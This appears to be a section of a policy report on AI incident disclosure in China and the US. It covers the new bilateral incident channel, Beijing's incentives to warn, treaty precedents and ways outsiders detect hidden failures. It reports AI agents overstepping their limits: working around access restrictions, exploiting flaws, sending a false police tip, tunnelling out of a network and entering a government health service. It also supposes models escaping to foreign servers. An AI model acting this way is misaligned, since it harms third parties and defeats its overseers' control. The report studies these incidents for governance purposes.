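Anthropic published another report on 9 October about less serious behaviour. Claude had submitted forms on real websites, worked around access restrictions and exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. Some were US government agencies, and the company notified each of them and briefed the White House.

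On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent. The public found out two days after the police.

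| Failure | Who disclosed it | Time from failure to public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai police database | The thief, then the foreign press | About 14 months from the first known exposure |
| DeepSeek database | Wiz, a US security firm | Unknown |
| ROME agent | The team that built it | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 in a sandbox | Frontier Security, a US firm | Unknown |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Unknown, with about a week between the two announcements |
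| Claude intrusion of January 2026 | Anthropic | About 8 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 83 days |

The American delays were long, but outsiders can at least measure them for the two Claude cases. The ROME team left out the date, so outsiders cannot work out how long its delay was.

An incident can also go unreported because the company has not noticed it. Anthropic did not know about the January intrusion for about seven months, although the evidence was in its own records. A Chinese company's four-hour deadline starts when it discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records could comply with the Measures and report nothing. Punishing late reports may even discourage some companies from looking for incidents.

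Openness may not explain all of the difference between the countries. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents of this kind, searched less thoroughly for them, or reported some privately to the CAC. We can't tell from the public record which of these explanations apply. American companies' reports were also not always entirely voluntary, because victims and a foreign government's testers could publish without the companies.

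### The pattern by type of failure

The first public account of an exposed database or a breach will probably come from a thief or a foreign security firm. A private developer would likely fix the problem quickly once someone pointed it out. A state body would be more likely to stay silent and have censors remove discussion of it, though the main evidence for this is one very large leak.

When a consumer product fails, the company will probably issue a statement within days, because customers and families will already be talking about the failure. Regulators may then tighten the rules for the whole industry.

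China's response is most predictable for software flaws. A Chinese company that finds one will probably tell MIIT no later than it tells anyone abroad, and officials will warn the public when they think it useful. They are likely to do so sooner if the software is foreign and many Chinese people use it.

China's response to a loss of control inside a laboratory is the hardest to predict, because ROME is the only well-documented Chinese case. Judging by that case, a harmless episode might be disclosed months later, in a technical paper that doesn't say when it happened. None of these cases involved criminals or a foreign state using a Chinese model in a large attack, so they are of little use for predicting how China would handle misuse.

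No known AI failure in China has been severe enough to test these expectations. The Xiaomi crash killed three people, and ROME apparently harmed nobody outside the company. Neither threatened public order or the reputation of the national leadership. The Shanghai leak, which did not involve AI, came closest. It affected perhaps 70% of China's population, and officials said less about it than about any other case here.

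## Whether Beijing would warn other governments

On 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan the next day. China was late to notify Russia of the Songhua spill in 2005, and the WHO had to ask China about the outbreak in Wuhan. An agreed channel would therefore be useful, but Beijing would still have to decide to use it.

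### The incident channel

China and the United States published nearly the same text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the Chinese version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes the American one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
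| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. More importantly, neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or obliges either government to report anything.

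The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a more ambitious arrangement, saying in a New York speech on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* adds that either government could use it to send a quick alert about its own models.

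A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had not said publicly which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The two governments could also disagree about whether an incident involved China's "own" model if, for example, criminals in a third country downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital.

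It is also unclear which Chinese ministry would give the warning. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge. Companies report network incidents to the CAC and software flaws to MIIT, so if trade officials ran the channel, the news would have to pass between ministries before it reached Washington.

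It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither government had announced a separate date by 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the summit as the exchange.

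American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 in an earlier attempt at regular talks on AI risks, but no second round followed under President Biden. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who have never tested a channel may well hesitate to use it to report an embarrassing accident.

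### Why Beijing might call first

The simplest reason for Beijing to warn another government is that it might need help. Suppose a Chinese model copied itself to rented servers in Virginia and kept attacking computers in China. Chinese police could not switch off the servers, but American officials and cloud companies could do so quickly if they knew where to look. Similarly, Framatome told the US government about the Taishan reactor in 2021 because it needed American technical help.

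Beijing might also fear that Washington would mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have not agreed which incidents to report to each other or how to respond to a report. One side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his argument. An AI agent that broke into an American power company from a Chinese address would look much like a state hacker. An early call from Beijing could persuade Washington to investigate before retaliating, though American officials might suspect the call was a cover story.

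Some harm would be impossible to keep inside China. If a Chinese model were damaging computers in several countries, their governments would probably trace the damage to China eventually, and they would then blame Beijing for both the accident and its failure to warn them.

Chinese leaders say they worry about losing control of AI. At the White House in September, Xi said China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development was "always under human control". Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because the technology could escape control, EconoTimes reports. The export proposal is better evidence of real concern than the speech, because controls would cost Chinese companies some business. But Beijing could have this concern and still prefer to handle an accident alone.

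Some Chinese scholars are optimistic about cooperation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Neither predicted that Beijing would report a particular accident.

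### Why it might keep quiet

A useful warning would contain information a rival would want. To help American engineers find an escaped model, Beijing might have to tell them what the model could do, which laboratory built it and how it got past the laboratory's defences. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even that. It would be hard to keep sensitive information out of a warning about a serious loss of control.

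Washington could also use the information against China's AI industry. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the new rules covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who reported an escaped model would give Washington another argument for such controls.

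According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators thought before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and they expected further restrictions whatever happened. On that view, a warning from Beijing might change little but would still give Washington details about Chinese laboratories.

A confidential warning might leak. CNN published Framatome's letters about Taishan within two weeks of the company's formal request for help. If an alert about a Chinese laboratory leaked too, the Chinese public could learn from American journalists about an accident that the Party had kept out of the domestic press. If Drexel and Kelley are right that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to prevent them, we should also expect few warnings.

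The United States has also shown some reluctance. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. If Washington said nothing about its own accidents, Chinese officials who favoured using the channel would find it harder to persuade their colleagues.

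### When a warning pays

The simple model of the cadre's choice can be adapted to this decision. Let C be the cost to Beijing if foreign governments learn of the incident, and B the extra cost if they learn that Beijing hid it, including the risk that they mistake it for an attack. Let q be the chance that they find out by themselves, and H the harm to China that foreign help would have prevented. A warning costs C. Silence has an expected cost of q(C + B) + H, so Beijing gains by warning when

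C < q(C + B) + H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C and B are both 10. If foreign help is useless (H = 0), a warning is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If help would prevent harm worth 4, the threshold falls to 30%. If it would prevent harm worth more than 10, Beijing should warn other governments even if there were no chance of discovery.

As a third option, officials in Beijing could keep quiet while they tried to contain the model, and call Washington only if they failed or the news began to leak. The warning would then come late, possibly after the hours when other governments could have done the most.

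### Calls refused and warnings given

China has a poor record of answering calls during crises. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and President Clinton could not reach Jiang Zemin by telephone for about a week. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan and made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. It later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

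These cases are an imperfect test because each time the Americans wanted to talk and Beijing saw itself as the injured party, so its silence was partly a protest. After an AI accident in China, Beijing would be the one with something to explain. Chinese officials have also taken calls at tense moments, as in October 2020, when the top American general, Mark Milley, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack.

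The refused calls suggest that China is slow to speak in the first hours of a crisis. Analysts often say this is because senior leaders must agree on a position before lower officials can comment. A duty officer on the AI channel might answer promptly but have no authority to confirm that a model had escaped.

Warnings that China initiated are closer to what an AI incident would require. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, while Japan's government said it had received none. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and had offered to move its own satellite.

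In July 2022, by contrast, a large Chinese rocket stage fell back to Earth out of control. NASA's head, Bill Nelson, complained that China had not shared specific information about the stage's path.

This record fits the model fairly well. An unannounced missile launch could provoke a dangerous response from the United States, so B was high. The falling rocket would probably land in the sea, and foreign radars could track it, so Beijing may have seen little benefit in sharing more. But neither the missile warning nor the satellite warning required China to admit a failure, because the launch was a planned test and the satellites had not collided.

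Washington has also been slow to share details of its accidents. On 2 October 2021 an American nuclear-powered submarine hit an underwater mountain in the South China Sea. The US Navy announced the collision five days later without saying exactly where it happened, and China's foreign ministry complained about the delay and the lack of detail.

### Treaties with a duty to notify

China has accepted legal duties to warn other countries about disease and nuclear accidents. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must assess a worrying event within 48 hours of hearing about it. It then asks four questions:

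- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

China has sometimes met this standard. Its scientists confirmed the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu at the end of March 2013, and the government notified the WHO on 31 March and shared genetic sequences. The first patients had fallen ill in February, but the delay was mostly due to the time needed to identify a new virus. Notification went much worse with COVID-19, although the same regulations applied. In 2013 national scientists had confirmed the disease before politics could interfere much. In Wuhan local officials held back the cases, and the central government's duty to notify is of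 little use until it knows about them.

The four questions would also work for AI. If an agent escaped inside a company's network, that would be unusual even if it harmed nobody, and if the agent might reach the internet, there would be a risk of international spread. Under this test Beijing would have to report the escape abroad, even though China's own cybersecurity rules probably would not require the company to report it to the state.

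The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a higher threshold. Governments wrote it in 1986, after the Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout, and China joined the following year. A country must "forthwith" notify any states the accident may affect, but only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. Notification is voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons.

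No known Chinese accident has tested this duty. According to the Chinese regulator, the gas leak at Taishan stayed inside the reactor's sealed systems, so China probably was not obliged to report it. We can learn little from China's compliance when the threshold is so high. An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear convention would exclude most laboratory accidents in the same way, and governments would probably also ask to exempt military AI. The Chinese and American militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and it might cover some military accidents.

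### Which failures would prompt a call

Beijing would gain least from warning other governments about a **machine that hurts people inside China**. If a software fault made a Chinese car dangerous, the same model might be on the road in Thailand or Germany, but the manufacturer would usually have to report the defect to regulators there. A diplomatic warning would add little, though it might arrive before the manufacturer's report.

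An **outage** would need no warning either, because foreign users would notice it at once. A **breach** could harm people abroad who did not know about it, but there is no sign that Beijing warned Washington about the US citizens whose records were in the Shanghai police leak.

The theft of an unreleased model would be a harder case. A warning would let foreign police help find the thieves and let foreign companies prepare for attacks. But Chinese officials would have to admit losing a valuable model, and they might suspect American intelligence of taking it. They would be very unlikely to alert Washington until they had ruled that out.

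**Misuse of a Chinese model in a large attack** would give Beijing a strong reason to speak early, because the victim's government might blame the Chinese state. But the victim would usually know first. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, Beijing might learn of the attack from the American side of the channel. It would then have to decide whether to answer and share what it knew. If a Chinese developer's records showed that customers were preparing an attack abroad, Beijing could warn the target before it happened, and Chinese officials could present the warning as responsible behaviour rather than an admission of failure.

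After a **loss of control inside a laboratory**, Beijing's decision would depend on whether the model had escaped. If staff contained it, q might be 5% and H zero. With C and B both at 10, the expected loss would be 1 from silence and 10 from a warning, so Beijing would almost certainly say nothing to foreign governments. If copies were running on American servers, q might be 80% and H 5. The expected loss from silence would then be 21, and a warning would be clearly better.

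An accident at an AI lab can become another country's problem. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, Beijing would have a good reason to explain the incident before the agency traced it to China.

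The hardest case would fall between those two situations, when a model had left its test environment and nobody knew how far it had gone. A warning would be most useful then, but Chinese officials could still hope to contain the model and avoid a damaging admission. They would also need to have heard from the laboratory, which might itself be hoping to contain the model without admitting anything.

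### Routes through international bodies

Most countries have no bilateral AI channel with Beijing, so any warning would have to reach them through ordinary diplomacy or an international organisation. China founded one such organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. Chinese officials said in 2025 that its purpose was to encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI and coordinate rules and standards. Those aims did not include a system for warning about accidents, and there is no public sign that members must notify one another of them.

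The organisation could still become a useful route for warnings. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, according to Asia Times. Countries that run their hospitals or ports on Chinese models would have good reason to ask for warnings about faults, and Beijing would have a commercial reason to keep them satisfied. But these countries might find it awkward to press their main supplier, and non-members would miss any warning shared only among members.

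In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on how to govern it. They give governments a place to discuss risks, but neither requires a government to report an incident.

General international law offers a weak basis for a duty to warn other governments. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The UN's International Law Commission later drafted articles requiring a state to tell others without delay about an emergency that could affect them. However, the articles cover only harm through physical consequences, and governments have not turned them into a treaty. In the middle of a crisis, Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a legal argument that an escaped AI model is comparable to a mine.

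The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code sets more precise deadlines for companies that sign it. For example, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of the developer's control. The first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies.

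A Chinese developer could also face conflicting duties to Chinese and European authorities. If the incident involved an unrepaired software vulnerability, Chinese rules would bar the developer from giving unpublished details to most foreign organisations, and a European regulator is not clearly an exception. The company would probably ask the Chinese authorities before sending anything to Brussels, which would give Beijing control over that warning too.

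## How outsiders detect undisclosed incidents

If Beijing said nothing about an AI failure, foreigners might still find out. A foreign business partner might tell them, as Fonterra and Framatome did in past incidents. Otherwise they would have to look for traces that Chinese officials can't control, such as attacks on foreign computers or copies of deleted posts.

### Working back from exported harm

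In January 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London used three patients abroad to estimate how many people were ill in Wuhan. The city had confirmed 41 cases by 16 January, while Thailand had found two infected travellers and Japan one. Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, published the result the next day. Their formula was

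total cases = cases detected abroad ÷ chance that any one case is detected abroad.

The chance of detection abroad depends on how often people travel and for how long an infected person could do so before being diagnosed. About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. The researchers allowed ten days between infection and detection, made up of five or six days before symptoms and four or five days after. This gives

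p = (3,301 ÷ 19,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.00174, or about 1 in 576.

Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 cases in Wuhan (3 × 576). The published estimate was 1,723, with a 95% confidence interval of 427 to 4,471, and even the lower bound was ten times the official count.

The estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. It fell to 996 if the airport served only the city's 11 million people, and rose to 2,155 if the window was eight days. The method also assumed that travellers were as likely to be infected as anyone else. The estimate was too high if wealthier people flew more and had more contact with the virus, and too low if some infected travellers went home before they fell ill.

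Later evidence supported the main conclusion. Chinese records compiled that February included 757 patients who had fallen ill by 10 January, a figure within the Imperial range. In *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021) estimated that Wuhan had detected only about 5% of its infections. Neither calculation can distinguish cases that officials hid from cases that nobody had found.

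Outsiders could use the same division after an AI failure:

- **Attack traffic.** Security researchers run decoy computers that exist only to attract attackers. Suppose the decoys occupy one in 100,000 internet addresses and an escaped agent probes addresses at random. If it reaches three decoys, it has probably probed about 300,000 addresses.
- **Rogue accounts.** If a platform finds 50 accounts that an agent has opened, and its checks usually catch a tenth of such accounts, there are probably about 500.
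- **Faulty outputs.** If foreign hospitals account for 2% of a medical model's use and report six similar errors, there may have been 300 worldwide.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. The Imperial team had airline data, but a developer doesn't have to publish how many people use its service in each country. The assumption of random probing would also fail if an agent chose its targets carefully.

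The absence of harm abroad is weak evidence that no incident has happened in China. Even with 1,700 COVID-19 cases in Wuhan, there was about a 5% chance that none would be detected in another country. If an AI model never leaves the laboratory, the probability of detecting a case abroad (p) is zero, and the formula can't be used to estimate the scale of an incident.

### Posts, leaks and archives

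Officials in Taiwan learned of the Wuhan outbreak from an online bulletin board. At about 2 a.m. on 31 December 2019, someone posted screenshots there of Li Wenliang's messages and a laboratory report. An hour later, a doctor at Taiwan's disease control agency shared them with colleagues. Philip Lo, the agency's deputy head, told the Taipei Times (2020) that the report looked genuine because it had no date or official stamp, as if a doctor had passed it on as soon as the results came in. According to TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus*, the original posts in China had quickly disappeared.

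Taiwan CDC contacted its counterpart in Beijing at 8 a.m. and emailed the WHO, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019). Beijing replied that evening with little more than Wuhan's public announcement. Without waiting for confirmation, Taiwanese officials began screening passengers from Wuhan on board their planes that same day, according to Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020).

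ProMED's warning began when a regular contributor saw a post on Weibo and emailed Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist who edits the service. Pollack sent the alert three hours later, just before midnight in New York, according to the Canadian site Pieuvre. It was almost 1 p.m. in Wuhan, about half an hour before the city's own announcement.

ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) relied on machine translations of the Chinese press. One Chinese reporter had called Wuhan's health hotline and confirmed that a leaked notice was real. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020) records that WHO headquarters saw ProMED's alert and told its office in China to ask the government for verification.

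An AI engineer's leaked screenshot could spread just as quickly, but no public hotline would confirm that a model had escaped. Chinese AI also has no close equivalent of ProMED. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory runs Scout, which follows Chinese-language technology news, but the selection in its *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) includes industrial policy and planning documents, which are unlikely to reveal an accident. Such services can also be hard to fund. ProMED's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* says the service began charging subscribers after exhausting its other options.

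Archives can help outsiders read reports that censors have removed. China Digital Times, a US-based site, saves deleted articles and publishes a monthly summary. In October 2026 it translated a censored article about faulty brake-pedal brackets in the Maextro V800, a luxury electric car from Huawei and the carmaker JAC. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) describes deleted opinion pieces and a high-level government investigation. An archive could preserve similar complaints about an AI product, including details that official reports left out.

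These collections contain only a small part of what censors remove. In February 2026 police detained two journalists who had accused local officials in Sichuan of seizing a construction project. China Media Project reports that China Digital Times archived 21 deleted articles about the case in five days, nearly twice as many as it had archived on all subjects the previous December. Researchers can build larger collections if they copy posts early. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor examined 2,970 protest posts from the second half of 2025 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that two-thirds were gone. Deletion rates were among the highest for protests by petitioners and victims of injury, so posts by people harmed by an AI system might also disappear quickly.

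Archivists can't save messages that censorship blocks before anyone receives them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which automatic censorship stopped a user's message from reaching a colleague. As AI makes such filtering cheaper, archives will probably capture less.

Leaked directives can show that officials are worried about a subject, but they often emerge too late to serve as a warning. In 2026 China Digital Times published 718 directives to the video platform LeTV dating from 2017 to 2020, according to Human Rights in China (2026). Leaks from companies can be more revealing. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes files from Geedge, a firm that sells censorship technology. The files identified customers in Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. A similar leak from an AI developer could include its incident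 records, but outsiders can't rely on one happening.

China is publishing less of the ordinary data that outsiders might use to spot a problem. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) reports that officials have stopped publishing hundreds of data series, including cremation figures, which can help researchers estimate deaths in an epidemic. In November 2025 the housing ministry also told two private firms to stop publishing property sales data, according to Trivium China's *Authorities order property data firms to stop publishing developer sales stats* (2025).

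Some of the lost sources would have helped outsiders follow AI companies. MERICS (2024), a German research institute, found that two databases of company records had shut out foreign users and that the academic database CNKI had suspended some foreign services. The science ministry had also stopped publishing how much major research grants were worth and who had proposed them. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out who owns a laboratory, what it works on and what its staff have published.

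### Technical signals

Outsiders can measure some failures directly. Monitoring services regularly connect to websites around the world, so they would notice within minutes if a large Chinese chatbot stopped answering. They could not tell whether the cause was a software fault, an attack or routine maintenance. Internet scans can also find unprotected systems, such as DeepSeek's exposed database.

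A model that misbehaves inside a company's network is much harder for outsiders to detect. When the ROME agent opened its tunnel to an outside computer, an observer on the internet would probably have seen only an ordinary encrypted connection.

Satellite images can show a data centre's size, its cooling equipment and its connection to the power grid, and thermal images may show whether it is running. If a laboratory shut down a whole cluster to stop a model, the buildings would cool and electricity use would fall, but the same would happen at the end of a training run or during repairs. Stopping a single program would leave no visible sign. Detailed power data would have to come from the grid operator or the company, and Chinese officials can restrict both.

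Outsiders can detect large failures on public roads without special instruments. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan in 2026, stranding passengers, and that the government then suspended new permits for such vehicles.

Researchers abroad can test an open-weight model for flaws and also compare its versions. If an old version leaked data in response to a certain phrase and a new one did not, and the developer had said nothing about safety, researchers could infer that the developer had quietly fixed a flaw. Comparing versions would still not reveal an accident inside the laboratory.

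### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents can be searched for Chinese cases, but they mostly contain what the press has already found. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically collects and classifies articles from news outlets it considers reputable.

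The AI Incident Database treats the ten rumour cases that Sichuan police publicised in 2024 as one incident, although two also have their own entries. The combined entry rests on a single Chinese news report about the police announcement. The OECD monitor's entry *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* lists seven articles from four days in December 2025, all from outlets outside China. The first entry depends on what police chose to announce and the second on what interested foreign editors, so an accident that neither group mentioned would probably be missing from both databases.

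Comparing countries by their recorded AI incidents is misleading because the share of incidents that becomes public differs between countries. Suppose journalists uncover half of the serious AI incidents in one country and a tenth of those in another. If a database lists ten from each, the first country has had 20 and the second 100. Nobody knows what share of China's incidents is reported, so its total can't be reliably corrected.

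Incident databases are slow and incomplete even where the press is free. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and found an average delay of 170 days before a report. They could check the pattern against collision reports that California requires companies to file. Outsiders have no similar check in China, because the CAC is not required to publish the reports it receives. When a database contains no examples of a particular failure, Abraham and colleagues advise readers to treat this as "absence of evidence".

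Near misses are especially likely to be missing from public records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely used system for collecting them in AI, although other dangerous industries have one. The OECD's definition of an incident requires harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. The same paper cites research on AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If staff at a Chinese laboratory were afraid to speak up, some failures might be missing from the company's own records too.

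### Intelligence services

Spies may be the only outsiders who could learn of a contained failure without the developer's cooperation. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers and collected employees' email. With similar access to an AI laboratory, an agency could read engineers' messages about a runaway model, possibly before the central government heard about it. The public can't know whether any agency has such access. Even with it, an agency might mistake a planned test for an accident.

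A foreign government that learns of an incident may also keep quiet, as the United States did at first over Taishan. A public warning could reveal how it knew, and the laboratory would then close the security gap. If the failure exposed a weakness in Chinese software, an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit it. The government might also want to raise the matter privately with Beijing, or fear awkward questions about its own laboratories.

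By about 1960, the CIA had reports of a 1957 explosion at a Soviet nuclear plant in the Urals, but it released them only in 1977, after requests under freedom of information law. Critics suspected the agency of withholding them to protect the American nuclear industry.

A government that learns of an incident may warn only a few allies. When experts from Taiwan visited Wuhan in January 2020, an official admitted to two family clusters among the patients. In one, a man had apparently infected his disabled wife, who could not have gone to the market. Taiwan sent a summary of the visit to "like-minded countries" but would not tell TIME which ones. Similarly, a hospital using a faulty Chinese model might not be told of the fault, even if its own government knew.

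### What each method would catch

The table assumes that the Chinese authorities and the developer say nothing.

| Failure | Exported harm | Posts, leaks and archives | Technical signals | Incident databases | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach or outage of an AI service | Good if the service has many foreign users | Good, through users' complaints or a thief's advertisement | Good for an outage; poor for a breach unless the data is exposed online | Fair, once the press has the story | Fair, but other methods will often be faster |
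| Deaths or damage from an AI-controlled machine | Good only if the same product is on sale abroad | Good for the accident; poor for the software's role | Poor, except for very large failures | Fair for the accident, often months late | Fair for the cause, if an agency can reach the manufacturer's logs |
| Misuse of a model in a large attack | Good if there are victims abroad | Fair, if a victim or an attacker talks | Good for the attack; poor for identifying the model | Fair, if a victim goes public | Good, especially for attacks on governments |
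| Contained loss of control in a laboratory | None | Poor, unless an insider leaks | Almost none | Almost none | Possible, but the public may never hear |
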